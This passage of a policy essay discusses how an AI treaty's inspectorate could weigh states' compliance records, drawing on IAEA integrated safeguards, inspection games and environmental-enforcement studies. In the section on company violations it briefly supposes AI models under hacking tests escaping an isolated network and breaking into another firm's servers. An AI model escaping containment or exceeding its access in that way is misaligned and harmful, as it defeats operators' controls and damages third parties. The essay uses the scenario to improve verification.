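People who call a state "reliable" may be referring to its compliance record, its transparency, its competence (whether its officials have the staff, skills and legal powers to do what the treaty requires) or political trust (other governments' belief that it means well). These often go together, but an inspectorate should distinguish them because they call for different responses.

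Suppose first that Brevia's declaration was eleven weeks late because only two people in its ministry handle declarations and one was ill. This is a failure of competence. Such failures were probably common in 2012. Besides the 71 states that were slow to answer the IAEA's requests, many states with an Additional Protocol fell behind on its declarations that year. According to Goldschmidt, 22 sent none, 24 left some out and 53 sent some late. An inspectorate that treated these lapses as signs of bad faith would have suspected all 99 states.

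The agency responds to poor cooperation mainly by helping the state. It can offer training, and since 2020 it has run a program called COMPASS to build up national safeguards systems. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined a new cycle of the program in 2024. If a state is unwilling to improve, the agency's director general may inform the board.

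Until the help works, though, the reason for the delay makes little difference to the inspectors. They arrive in Brevia with an out-of-date declaration and need the same extra time to check it whether the official was ill or under orders. The reason should decide whether the inspectorate sends trainers or files a complaint. A government could also pretend to be short of staff, so the inspectorate should watch what happens after it offers help. Cooley and Moran suggest that a state might acknowledge a request within a month and estimate when it will answer, which even a two-person office can do.

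South Korea is a harder case because it committed a violation but was open about it, disclosing its scientists' undeclared experiments in 2004. By 2014 the IAEA listed both South Korea and Libya, which had once had a secret weapons program, as states under integrated safeguards. A past violation therefore did not permanently exclude a state from lighter inspection. In planning inspections, it matters more whether inspectors have accounted for the undeclared material and resolved their remaining questions than whether the state was once caught. Counting a disclosed violation against a state forever would also give governments a strong reason to hide any they discovered.

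Suppose that Brevia is a close ally of the country that pays the largest share of the inspectorate's budget, and that it still refuses remote readings of its power meters. The inspectorate can't use that friendship, or allies' assurances that Brevia has nothing to hide, to estimate what a data center computed last month. IAEA planners consider whether remote monitoring is possible in a state, and where it isn't, they choose other measures to meet the same objective. At the end of 2013, the agency was using remote monitoring in only 22 states, so a state's refusal or inability to allow it was not a sign of guilt. Inspectors would read Brevia's meters in person, so Brevia would receive more visits than Aldora despite the alliance.

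Refusing access is different from refusing an optional measure. Goldschmidt considers unjustified limits on access or sampling by far the most important sign that a state might be hiding something, and much more worrying than late reports. Inspectors met such limits in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria before the IAEA found those states in noncompliance, and they also met them in South Korea. Cooley and Moran mostly treat poor access as adding to the work, while Goldschmidt also treats it as evidence about what the state is doing.

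Goldschmidt is probably right that obstruction is evidence of cheating, but the list contains only states that broke the rules. To know how strong the evidence is, we would need to know how often honest states obstruct inspectors. Suppose that 2 states in 100 are cheating, that both obstruct inspectors, and that 10 of the 98 honest states do so as well, perhaps to protect commercial secrets. Then 2 of the 12 states that obstruct inspectors are cheating, or about 17%. That is more than eight times the average, but a state that obstructs inspectors is still probably honest. Obstruction deserves a prompt follow-up at the site, and the treaty could make it a violation itself. But it would be wrong to conclude from the locked gate that Brevia is training a forbidden model.

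### Counterparts for an AI treaty

Each of the IAEA's factors has a plausible AI counterpart. A treaty would have to define the counterparts proposed below much more exactly.

| IAEA factor | AI counterpart | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and conclusion | Which optional parts of the treaty the state has accepted, and the inspectorate's latest yearly finding | Objectives, available measures and the plan |
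| Fuel cycle and capabilities | Registered chips, cluster sizes, chip factories and computing power rented abroad | Possible routes and their priority |
| National accounting system | Quality of the national AI regulator, including whether it audits operators before they declare their chips | How many checks inspectors can share or skip |
| Ability to use certain measures | Remote power meters, sealed logs and visits without notice | Choice of measures and number of visits |
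| Cooperation | Punctual and accurate chip declarations, time spent waiting at the gate, and answers to questions | Length and number of visits |
| Experience in the state | Unresolved anomalies, past violations and local conditions such as war | Follow-up visits and choice of equipment |

For chip declarations, accuracy probably matters more than punctuality, because punctual declarations are of little use if they are always wrong. To measure accuracy, inspectors could pick 500 serial numbers from Brevia's register and look for the chips. If ten are missing, the error rate is 2%, which they can compare with Aldora's even if the two registers differ in size.

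Anomalies need more care, because an open state produces more of them. Suppose Aldora's meter readings show 40 unusual patterns in a year, and its operators explain 39 of them within a month. Brevia shares so little that inspectors notice only three, and nobody explains them. Counting all anomalies would penalize Aldora. Counting only those unresolved after a deadline would give Aldora one and Brevia three. Cooley and Moran stress that the IAEA routinely comes across anomalies and that an anomaly is not a finding of noncompliance.

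A national regulator can give the IAEA limited help. The agency's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) calls the effectiveness of the national system an important factor. In Europe, the agency has saved money through joint inspections, equipment and training with Euratom. But a regulator is usually part of the government, so Cooley and Moran say the IAEA must assume that the regulator would be complicit if the state diverted material. When they wrote, the agency had not worked out how to use national regulators' records to save effort without making safeguards less effective.

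A regulator may be more useful for AI, because private companies own many of the chips and might break the treaty without their government's knowledge. An honest regulator could catch a company that hid a training run, so its audits would be evidence that no company had done so, but they would be very little evidence that the government had not ordered a hidden run itself. Aldora's regulator could therefore save inspectors some work in checking for errors and company fraud, but inspectors should still draw their own sample of racks.

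Planners would also have to avoid counting one fact several times. Brevia's refusal of remote readings could count as a missing measure, as poor cooperation and as bad experience, and might also influence the yearly finding. If each of these added inspection days, Brevia would be given extra days up to four times for one decision. Officials could prevent this by recording each fact once, beside the task it makes harder.

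Voluntary openness should work the same way. Cooley and Moran would let the IAEA reduce or drop an activity when something a state offers beyond its obligations meets the same objective. Aldora's meter readings would therefore mean fewer visits to read meters, but no fewer checks on serial numbers, because a power meter can't replace those.

### Facts to leave out

The IAEA says that its factors exclude political and other extraneous considerations and that it doesn't use the factors to rate or grade states. But Bytchkov and Cooley report that people have questioned how objective some factors are, particularly cooperation and the competence of national systems. An AI treaty could reduce that problem by requiring officials to name the inspection task that a fact makes easier or harder, and they should leave out any fact for which they can't name one.

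A state's alliances, United Nations votes, trade disputes and leaders' speeches all fail this test. So does its general reputation for honesty, unless someone can point to the declaration or visit behind it. Membership in other treaties is less obvious. Goldschmidt wanted more scrutiny of states' general support for the nonproliferation regime, and pointed out that Egypt, Syria and Thailand had ratified neither the Additional Protocol nor the nuclear test ban treaty. Cooley and Moran don't count the lack of an Additional Protocol as poor cooperation, because accepting one is voluntary. The lack still matters under the first factor, because it leaves inspectors with less access. A state's failure to ratify the test ban gives nuclear inspectors no extra work at its reactors. Similarly, its refusal to sign a separate declaration on AI ethics shouldn't affect how many racks inspectors check.

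The best case for an exception concerns the form of government. In a country with a free press, independent courts and strong unions, an engineer who knew of a secret training run might well reveal it. That could raise the chance of detection more than another week of inspections would. But "democracy" is too broad a label, and democracies have kept large military programs secret for years. A treaty could instead count specific safeguards, such as private interviews between inspectors and engineers and legal protection for people who report violations. Democracies would probably do better on this measure, but any government could adopt these safeguards, and inspectors could test whether they work.

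Technical skill should also stay out of the calculation, at least at first, although the IAEA does consider what a state's engineers can do. A country with few AI researchers may need as much inspection as one with many, because researchers can move or work remotely, and anyone can download published code. Chips and chip factories are also much easier to count than skill is to measure. Until planners can judge skill reliably, it would be safer to assume that every state with enough chips could find people to use them.

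### When a company breaks the rules

South Korea's government said its scientists had acted without telling senior officials. This could happen often with AI, because companies run many of the largest data centers and may not tell their governments everything their systems are doing, or even know it themselves.

Suppose an AI company in Aldora tests how well its models can hack, and the models get out of the supposedly isolated test network and break into another company's servers. The break-in would matter to inspectors, even though it would not by itself violate a cap on training, because they might otherwise have relied on the company's word that its systems were isolated.

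Under an AI treaty, an incident like this should first count against the company and its data centers. Inspectors could check network connections there more closely and rely less on the operator's own logs. The incident would be weak evidence about Aldora's other companies, so extra inspections at their sites would be hard to justify.

A state's record should include its government's part in any violation by a company. The violation should count against the state if officials ordered it, knew and said nothing, or failed to act within a fixed period after learning of it. Finding a violation and reporting it promptly should count in the state's favor, even though the violation may still put the state in breach of the treaty. Counting every company failure against the state would give governments a reason to hide incidents, and a country with dozens of AI companies would collect a worse record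 than one with a single state laboratory. But if company failures never counted, a government could have a friendly company carry out a forbidden run and then deny knowing about it.

The same approach works across borders. Suppose the Brevian company that rents 250,000 H100-equivalents in Corvia misreports a training run there. Inspectors would do more work at the site in Corvia, because the chips are there. They might also inspect the company's data centers in Brevia more closely, because those probably use the same logging software. Brevia would then receive more inspection days even though its government had done nothing wrong. Brevia's own record would change only if its government refused to make the company hand over its logs.

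## Setting how much a good record may reduce inspection

Aldora's openness has so far saved its inspectors some work without making them less likely to catch a violation. A treaty could go further and accept a lower chance of detecting violations in states with good records. The IAEA has made this kind of concession since 2001, when the first states came under integrated safeguards.

### What integrated safeguards save

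To qualify, a state must accept the Additional Protocol, which requires it to report on uranium mining, research and future nuclear plans as well as its nuclear material. It then typically faces several years of closer scrutiny before the IAEA draws the broader conclusion. After that, the agency has to complete the practical arrangements for a new inspection plan. In August 2014 the IAEA had such plans for 53 states, each of which got fewer inspections as a result.

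The clearest reduction is in checks of spent fuel at power reactors. Inspectors normally check it every quarter, but under integrated safeguards they may come once a year. The longer gap is easier to accept because the agency has found no sign of a hidden reprocessing plant, which the state would need to extract the plutonium. If the agency had missed one, the state could have bomb parts long before the yearly check.

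Jill Cooley and co-authors estimated in 2022 that ending the quarterly inspections at light-water reactors had saved several hundred inspection days. Herman Nackaerts and a co-author put the total saving in 2004 at about 5% of all person-days of inspection, and the saving at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel at about 20%. The overall figure is probably lower because the agency kept inspecting the most sensitive plants closely and many states did not qualify.

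Less is known about how much these savings reduce detection. Bytchkov and Cooley report that the agency's plans for individual states are internal documents that even the state concerned cannot see, and that nobody has independently assessed how effective or efficient the plans are.

### A larger estimate from regression

A regression analysis published in 2024 suggests much bigger savings. It used the IAEA's yearly totals from 1980 to 2022 to explain annual person-days of inspection. Four variables measured the agency's workload: the amount of nuclear material and the numbers of facilities, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Additional Protocols in force. Three measured possible sources of savings: the number of states under integrated safeguards, the number of remote data streams, and voluntary contributions from member states. The last variable was the year.

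In the full model, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days of inspection a year. The estimate was statistically significant and barely changed when the model left out the number of facilities.

But 176 person-days per state is hard to believe. The agency applied integrated safeguards in 69 states in 2022, so the total saving would have been about 12,200 person-days a year. In 2019, the agency's inspectors spent only about 13,100 days in the field worldwide, including travel and rest. The states under integrated safeguards also include the Holy See, Monaco and Palau, which have practically nothing to inspect, so inspectors would hardly have spent a day in each even without integrated safeguards.

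The problem is probably the data. The analysis had only one worldwide total for each of 43 years, and most of the variables rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. It also counted Monaco and Canada as one state each, even though any large saving in inspection from integrated safeguards must come mostly from the few states with large nuclear industries.

The Additional Protocol is another reason for caution, because in the same model each additional protocol went with an increase in person-days about as large as the saving from integrated safeguards. Every state under integrated safeguards also has a protocol, so the two effects would nearly cancel out. The analysis treats the increase as temporary, on the grounds that the extra scrutiny ends once a state qualifies, but the regression did not test this.

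The results were weaker for the number of inspections than for person-days. None of the three possible savings had a significant effect in the full model. Integrated safeguards became significant only in models that left out the workload variables. In those models, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about ten fewer inspections a year, but the models explained little of the variation.

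The direction of the effect is plausible and fits the earlier estimates, but the 5% and 20% figures are a better guide to its size than 176 person-days per state.

The findings on remote monitoring matter for Aldora, which lets the inspectorate read its power meters from abroad. The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved it about 277 person-days in 2010. In the regression, however, more data streams were associated with more person-days of inspection, possibly because inspectors used the time they saved for other work. An AI treaty that promised Aldora fewer inspections in return for its readings would have to specify whether inspectors could do this too.

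### What a discount would cost in detection

An AI inspectorate could not save much by replacing quarterly checks with yearly ones. In nuclear inspections, one count of spent fuel can cover the whole year, because fuel removed in March is still missing in December. But a server rack that ran a forbidden job in March would look normal by then, so inspectors would still have to check its records for March.

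Suppose inspectors visited Aldora once a year and sampled from all four quarters' records. Aldora has 10,000 racks, so there would be 40,000 quarterly records. To have a 90% chance of catching a violation that used ten racks for one quarter, inspectors would need to check about 8,227 records, the same work as checking 2,057 each quarter. They would save only travel, and they might discover the violation up to nine months later than with quarterly visits.

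A real discount would therefore require a lower detection target. Under the sampling rule, if ten racks are misused, lowering the target from 90% to 50% cuts the sample from about 21% of Aldora's racks to about 7%. The table compares discounts of different sizes.

| Share of the full sample | Racks checked each quarter | Person-days a year | Chance of catching ten misused racks |
|---|---|---|---|
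| 100% | 2,057 | 103 | 90% |
| 80% | 1,645 | 82 | 83% |
| 50% | 1,028 | 51 | 66% |
| 33% | 670 | 34 | 50% |
| 25% | 514 | 26 | 41% |

*Assumes that one inspector checks 80 racks a day, as before.*

Cutting Aldora's inspections by a fifth lowers the detection probability by only seven percentage points, but each further cut of the same size lowers it by more than the one before. The multiplier of 0.8 for a punctual state, suggested at the start, would therefore be a mild concession.

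A larger discount also makes up sooner for the extra inspection a state must first accept to qualify. Suppose Aldora had to accept 150 person-days a year for three years, a total of 141 more than under the normal schedule. A discount of a fifth would save about 21 person-days a year, so the inspectorate would need nearly seven years to recover the extra days. With a 50% detection target, it would need about two. An inspectorate that was short of staff would therefore have a strong reason to choose the lower target, regardless of the effect on security.

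### Dividing a fixed staff between two states

Game theorists have worked on this problem for decades. An early example is Kilgour and Avenhaus's *The optimal distribution of IAEA inspection effort* (1994), a report for Canada's foreign ministry. In an inspection game, the inspectorate decides how to divide its staff, and each state decides whether to break the rules, knowing it might be caught.

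Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, studied a game with two states and inspectors who can miss violations. They found that the inspectorate should divide its days between the states in fixed shares if each extra day raises the chance of detection by less than the day before. If each extra day raises it by more, the inspectorate should pick one state at random and spend all its days there.

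Suppose the inspectorate has 100 person-days for two states, and that spending all 100 in one state gives a 90% chance of catching a violation there. If 50 days give a 66% chance, as in the table, splitting the time equally gives that chance in both states. Spending all 100 days in one state chosen at random gives only a 45% chance in each, because inspectors visit each state half the time. But if 50 days gave only a 20% chance, perhaps because inspectors needed two months to reconstruct anything useful from the logs, choosing at random would be better.

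Sampling racks is the first kind of case, so each state should get a definite share, though not necessarily an equal one. Because of the delays at Brevia's gate, the full sample might give only a 68% chance of catching a violation there, compared with 90% in Aldora. If the inspectorate has enough staff to check 4,114 racks a quarter across the two states, checking about 1,440 in Aldora and 2,674 in Brevia would make the chance 79% in each. This would take about 72 person-days a year in Aldora and 134 in Brevia.

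If the inspectorate went further and cut Aldora's sample to 670 racks, the chance of detection would fall to 50% in Aldora and rise only to 88% in Brevia. This is a bad trade unless Brevia has more to gain from cheating than Aldora does.

Later work extends these games to many states. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) gives a method for assigning staff to suspect facilities in several countries when each government acts in its own interest. In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011), Avenhaus and Canty look for a rational way to divide inspections among states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, concentrating on what it takes to deter cheating.

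A simple version of the deterrence condition shows how little a clean record may prove. Let *g* be what a government would gain from a violation that nobody detects, *L* what it would lose if inspectors caught it, and *P* the detection probability. On average, the government gains (1 − *P*) × *g* − *P* × *L* from cheating. It has no reason to cheat if

***P* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).**

At a 90% detection probability, this holds for any government whose gain from an undetected violation would be at most nine times its loss if caught. At 50%, it holds only if the gain is no bigger than the loss. Aldora may have complied under full inspection only because inspectors would probably have caught a violation, so its clean record doesn't show that it would behave equally well under the lower target.

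The record would be better evidence if Aldora had also complied when it had little fear of being caught, for example before the inspectorate was fully staffed. But inspectors would also have been less likely to notice a violation then. If an inspectorate wants to reduce inspections substantially for a good record, it should probably do so gradually and watch for changes in the errors and unexplained anomalies it finds.

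### When a bad record brings more inspection

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental regulation, where many firms seem to obey the rules although inspections are rare and fines are low. In 1988, Winston Harrington offered an explanation in which a regulator divides firms into two groups by past compliance. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the target group, which faces more frequent inspections and higher fines. It can leave that group only after passing an inspection.

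The model assumes that an inspection always reveals whether a firm is complying, that the law limits the size of fines, and that firms minimize their costs over an unlimited future. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) also assumes that the regulator knows what compliance costs the firm.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with the following numbers.

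| | Good-record group | Target group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |
| Average fine per period for a firm that always violates | 10 | 150 |
| What can move a firm to the other group | An inspection finds a violation | An inspection finds compliance, which gives a 90% chance of moving |

Suppose compliance costs a firm 200 per period, and the firm values each period's money at 90% of the previous period's. If it considered only the present, it would violate in both groups, because the average fine is 150 even in the target group. But a firm that complies in the target group has a 45% chance per period of returning to the good-record group, where violations cost it almost nothing. By Friesen's formula, compliance in the target group is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 352.5 per period. If an inspected, compliant firm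 had only a 10% chance of moving back, the limit would be 172.5, and this firm would always violate.

Over the long run, the firm spends about 31% of its time in the target group, so it complies about that often. The regulator inspects it in about 29% of periods. If the regulator inspected at random at that rate and always charged the maximum fine of 300, the average fine per period would be about 88, too low for the firm ever to comply. Sorting firms by their records can therefore increase compliance without extra inspectors.

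However, this firm complies only when it is in the target group. In the good-record group, it violates in every period, and the regulator notices only one violation in five. A regulator that wants to reduce total pollution might reasonably accept this, but it would be unacceptable under a treaty meant to prevent even one dangerous training run.

Friesen shows that sorting by record gives no advantage if the goal is full compliance. Moving to the target group is no threat to a firm that always complies, so inspections and fines in the good-record group must be enough on their own to deter it from violating. With a maximum fine of 300 and a compliance cost of 200, the regulator would have to inspect firms in two-thirds of periods, the same as without groups.

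Friesen also found an arrangement that needs fewer inspections than Harrington's when partial compliance is enough. The regulator moves firms into the target group at random and lets them out once an inspection finds them in compliance. It never inspects firms outside the group, because they violate anyway. If an AI inspectorate copied this arrangement, states in good standing could cheat without being inspected until they were randomly moved into the target group.

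The prospect of lighter inspection improves people's compliance, but by much less than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University each make 61 decisions to comply or violate, for money, under seven combinations of costs and rules. When compliance cost 200 and participants in the target group had a 90% chance of leaving it if an inspection found them compliant, the model predicted no violations in that group. Participants there violated 37% of the time. When the chance of leaving was only 10%, the model predicted that they would always violate, but they did so 49% of the time.

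In the good-record group, participants with the same compliance cost violated 86% to 89% of the time, which is closer to the model's prediction of 100%. This is the more worrying result for a treaty that would reward good records with lighter inspection.

### Evidence from factories and workplaces

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others.

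The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. Left to its own judgment, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of the regulator's choices. In the model, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

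This is good evidence that officials' judgment can be useful, and a rule based only on capacity would leave it out. But the threefold difference comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so even officials who choose well can miss a lot.

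The Site-Specific Targeting program of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allows a more direct test of what inspections achieve. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), OSHA listed the workplaces whose injury rates had been highest two years earlier, then picked some at random for inspection. The listed workplaces had rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Because the choice was random, researchers could compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA had not picked.

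Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each OSHA inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have worked nearly as well.

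OSHA had already been choosing workplaces by their record, so a good part of the possible gain came from using the available information better. This suggests that a table with one multiplier for late declarations and another for delays would be too crude for an AI inspectorate, even if the multipliers were roughly right. The inspectorate might do better by estimating where an extra inspection day would most increase the chance of detection, as in the example of Brevia's gate.

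However, both studies concern firms, which may be poor guides to states for several reasons. The first is that a treaty would produce much less evidence. Regulators inspect thousands of workplaces, and many of these have injuries that officials can count. An AI treaty might have only 50 members. If one member cheated each year and inspectors caught half of the violations, they would need about 20 years to collect ten cases. Ten cases are far too few to train a model to predict the next violation, and the technology would have changed greatly by then.

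Past behavior is probably also more informative about firms than about governments. A plant with an old boiler and no filters will keep polluting because the problem is in its equipment. A government chooses whether to break a treaty, often in secret, and might do so only once. It can also read the inspectorate's rules and behave well in every way the inspectorate measures.

Penalties also work differently for states than for firms. A regulator can fine a firm and send inspectors back without the owner's consent, but a state can refuse entry or leave the treaty. If Brevia's government expected one bad finding to bring years of heavy inspection, it might withdraw, which firms in Harrington's model cannot do.

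Finally, OSHA and the Gujarat regulator were trying to reduce total harm across all plants, so if a clean plant gets slightly worse when it is inspected less, improvements at a dirty plant can make up for it. But under an AI treaty, one forbidden model in Aldora could be just as dangerous however well Brevia behaved.

The studies support inspecting more where there are specific reasons to expect trouble. They give much weaker support for leaving a well-behaved state almost uninspected, because even a small chance of a very serious violation there could outweigh the inspection days saved.

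### A floor that no record can lower

A treaty that allows discounts should therefore set a minimum level of inspection for every state, to apply after all other adjustments. Friesen's result is one reason to do this. If the aim is to prevent every violation, inspection of states with good records must be enough to deter them without the threat of harsher treatment later.

Discounts also weaken the evidence that justifies them. Suppose a government misused ten racks in every quarter of a year. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting this each quarter, the government would have one chance in 10,000 of finishing the year with a clean record. At 50%, its chance would be one in 16, and at 20%, about two in five. If a discount lowered the detection probability in Aldora to 20%, inspectors would learn very little from its next clean year, but the inspectorate would probably still count it as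 another year of good behavior.

Some good records are false. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply. This method also misses firms whose rates look low because they report inaccurately, or because their dangerous conditions have not yet hurt anyone badly. Much of a state's record under an AI treaty would likewise come from its own declarations. Without regular site inspections, a government that lied consistently could look better than one that reported its mistakes.

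The IAEA keeps something like a minimum level of inspection, even for states with good records. In 2014 it told its members that checking nuclear material accounts in the field would remain at the core of safeguards, and that it would keep concentrating effort on the most sensitive stages of the fuel cycle. The heavy inspection of trusted states' enrichment plants in 2019 fits this policy.

For AI, a detection probability would be a better floor than a number of days. If better algorithms cut the racks needed for a forbidden run from ten to four, as could happen within a year, 34 person-days in Aldora would give only a 24% chance of catching the run. Inspectors would need about 80 person-days to keep the chance at 50%. A floor written in days could become far too low before the treaty's first review conference.

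Negotiators would still have to choose the probability. A floor of 50% would deter governments that would lose at least as much from being caught as they would gain from succeeding, which might include a state that depended on imported chips and would lose its supply if caught. Deterring a government that expected a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model would take a higher floor, perhaps close to the full 90%, which would leave little room for any discount. Nobody can measure these gains and losses well, so it would be sensible to start with a high floor, say 80%, and lower it only if experience supported the change. At 80%, Aldora would get about 74 person-days of inspection a year.

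A floor would also make inspection less flexible. Avenhaus and Kilgour warn that fixing in advance how inspectors must divide their effort can waste a lot of it. With a 50% floor, ten states like Aldora would tie up about 335 person-days a year, which the inspectorate could not move to Brevia even if it had good reason to suspect a violation there. But the floor would cover the first checks in each state, which add the most to the chance of detection. The inspectorate could keep a separate reserve for emergencies.

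The minimum should cover the kinds of checks as well as their number. Otherwise the inspectorate could meet it by reading meters remotely or by visiting the same convenient data center every time. Every declared site, including those that have never had a problem, should have some chance of an unannounced visit each quarter. The minimum should also include some in-person checks of serial numbers.

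A good record should not excuse any state from keeping sealed logs. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment in which auditors who caught someone cheating also examined other years. If the auditors examined only future years, people could cheat until an audit and then report honestly while they were being watched. People complied more when the auditors examined past years, which ruled out that strategy. Pollution regulators often can't look back this way, because nobody can measure last year's smoke. AI inspectors could, if the inspectorate stored the sealed logs for several years. It could then check only a small part of Aldora's logs each quarter and return to the rest if it found a reason to.

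## Guarding the judgment against bias

Someone has to decide that Aldora's record is good before it can get a discount. A floor limits the harm a biased official can do, but Brevia's government will still want to know who judges it, on what evidence, and whether an ally of the inspectorate's largest donor would get the same treatment. IAEA members asked similar questions between 2012 and 2014, in a long dispute over the State-level concept.

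### What the objectors feared

The IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, began applying safeguards plans written for individual states in 2001. Mayhew, in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2020), found no serious challenge to the practice until June 2012, when some governments questioned it at a meeting of the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency. In September, delegates to the agency's General Conference argued over a paragraph in a draft resolution about the "further evolution" of the state-level concept, according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2012), which paraphrases the speakers.

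Russia's delegate wanted the paragraph deleted because nobody had yet developed clear criteria for the next stage. The delegate said the Secretariat was working "behind closed doors" and that its approaches "might well introduce political and subjective considerations" into what should be an objective exercise. Russia supported integrated safeguards, which the Board had accepted in 2002. But it believed the Secretariat was now asking states for more than their agreements required, and it wanted the Board to decide.

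Iran's delegate also warned that the concept could politicize the Secretariat's work, and Syria's said it had implications for existing agreements. Nigeria's delegate called it a work in progress that needed clarification. Brazil was willing to amend the paragraph instead of deleting it, and Argentina accepted its substance but said states needed more information. Iran and Syria had obvious reasons to resist closer scrutiny, but the milder complaints from Brazil, Argentina and Nigeria are harder to dismiss.

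Mayhew's interviews with former officials and diplomats help explain the timing. In June 2011 the Board had found Syria in noncompliance, largely on the basis of American intelligence, and some governments were uncomfortable that the agency used it. The agency had also called its work "information-driven safeguards", which some states took to mean that foreign intelligence would drive inspections. It dropped the phrase after 2011, but the suspicion remained. In October 2014, Russia's governor on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, said the Secretariat seemed to expect states to "simply trust" its choice of information. He feared the Secretariat could become a "supranational structure" for collecting and analyzing intelligence.

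Arms Control Law's *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG's 2013 Report on the State Level* (2014), a blog post, predicted that the IAEA would pay less attention to "good states" and constantly scrutinize "suspect states", and that politics would influence which list a state was on. It also argued that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states would never accept such treatment themselves.

Some states also expected unequal treatment under identical agreements. One of the six State-specific factors is the technical ability of a country's own nuclear accounting system, and developing countries are the least likely to have an advanced one. According to Mayhew, a state about to enter integrated safeguards worried that it could lose the broader conclusion because its national system was weak. Mayhew considers this unlikely, because the factors are not minimum requirements and the agency would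 help the state improve, but concedes that the agency might, in theory, be unable to draw the conclusion in a year when it lacked the staff to make up for the weakness.

### The case for the concept

Canada's delegate told the 2012 conference that the agency had used a State-level approach there for seven years, with welcome gains in efficiency. Australia had had one for over ten years. The American delegate called the concept "not new or radical", and the British delegate saw no need for the Board to approve it because the agency's legal powers would stay the same. Russia replied that Canada and Australia were really describing integrated safeguards. The objection was fair, since both countries already had the broader conclusion and the agency's judgment had mostly worked in their favor.

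Laura Rockwood, a senior lawyer at the IAEA until November 2013, made a fuller case in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014). A comprehensive agreement obliges the agency to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. The agency had missed Iraq's secret program while evaluating facilities one by one, so it needed to combine everything it knew about a state. The drafters of the model agreement had rejected a South African proposal to limit inspections to reported material. Rockwood feared that some critics of the concept were trying to restore that limit. If they succeeded, a state without an Additional Protocol, such as Iran, could stop the agency from investigating signs of hidden work.

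This is persuasive about the agency's right to look for undeclared material. It doesn't show that the agency judges states fairly, because officials with every right to look could still look harder in some countries for bad reasons. Rockwood accepted that some states had genuine concerns and that the Secretariat needed to explain itself better.

Even the Board's earlier consent was ambiguous. In 2002 the Board had "taken note" of the framework for integrated safeguards. Mayhew writes that taking note usually counts as approval, while Rockwood calls it a neutral acknowledgment. An AI treaty could avoid that dispute by listing which changes to its inspection rules need a vote.

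### What the Secretariat promised, and what it settled

The Secretariat's first explanation, an 11-page report in August 2013, was poorly received. At the Board meeting that discussed it, according to Mayhew's sources, one senior official said the State-level concept differed from integrated safeguards and another said they were the same. The Secretariat then asked governments for written questions and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. Its second report, in August 2014, was several times longer, and even some of the most vocal critics received it well.

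A later project tested how much the two reports had settled. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, organized it with a research center in Moscow. The project's publication, *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), contains papers written jointly by American, Russian and other experts, many of them former diplomats or IAEA officials. The table lists the objections, the Secretariat's answers, and what these experts still found lacking.

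| Objection | The Secretariat's answer | What the experts still found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Officials could invent reasons for suspicion | A closed list of six factors | A clear account of how staff assess factors such as cooperation |
| States with the same agreement could get unequal treatment | Uniform procedures, and committee review of every new approach | Comparison of the plans for different states |
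| The staff plan in secret | Consultation with each state, particularly about inspections on its territory | Access to the plans |
| The agency could gain powers that states never granted | No new rights or duties for either side | Little, as the experts agreed on this principle |
| Foreign intelligence could decide the result | Critical review of all outside information | A public explanation of how staff check it |

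*Answers from the IAEA's 2013 report and the IAEA's 2014 report; remaining concerns from NTI.*

The legal dispute seems largely settled. In 2015 the General Conference called on the Secretariat to keep strictly to existing agreements and to consult each state about its plan. The argument about objectivity continued, partly because the reform had made the agency's work harder to check. In 1991 the agency had given member states its Safeguards Criteria, so governments could see what inspectors were supposed to do at each type of facility. The newer plans are internal. Russia's complaint about secrecy therefore had some merit, even if its motives were mixed.

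The Secretariat also said its aim was "not to shift verification effort from one group of States to another". The published figures for 2014 and 2019 are consistent with this. A large shift from "good" to "suspect" states should have reduced the combined share of field days spent in Japan, Germany and Canada, but that share rose slightly. However, some of the savings from integrated safeguards came before 2014, so these figures would not show where the agency used those savings.

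An AI inspectorate with a fixed staff should not make the same promise. If it spends fewer days inspecting Aldora, its inspectors will use the saved days elsewhere, and it would be more honest to publish where.

### Implementation since 2014

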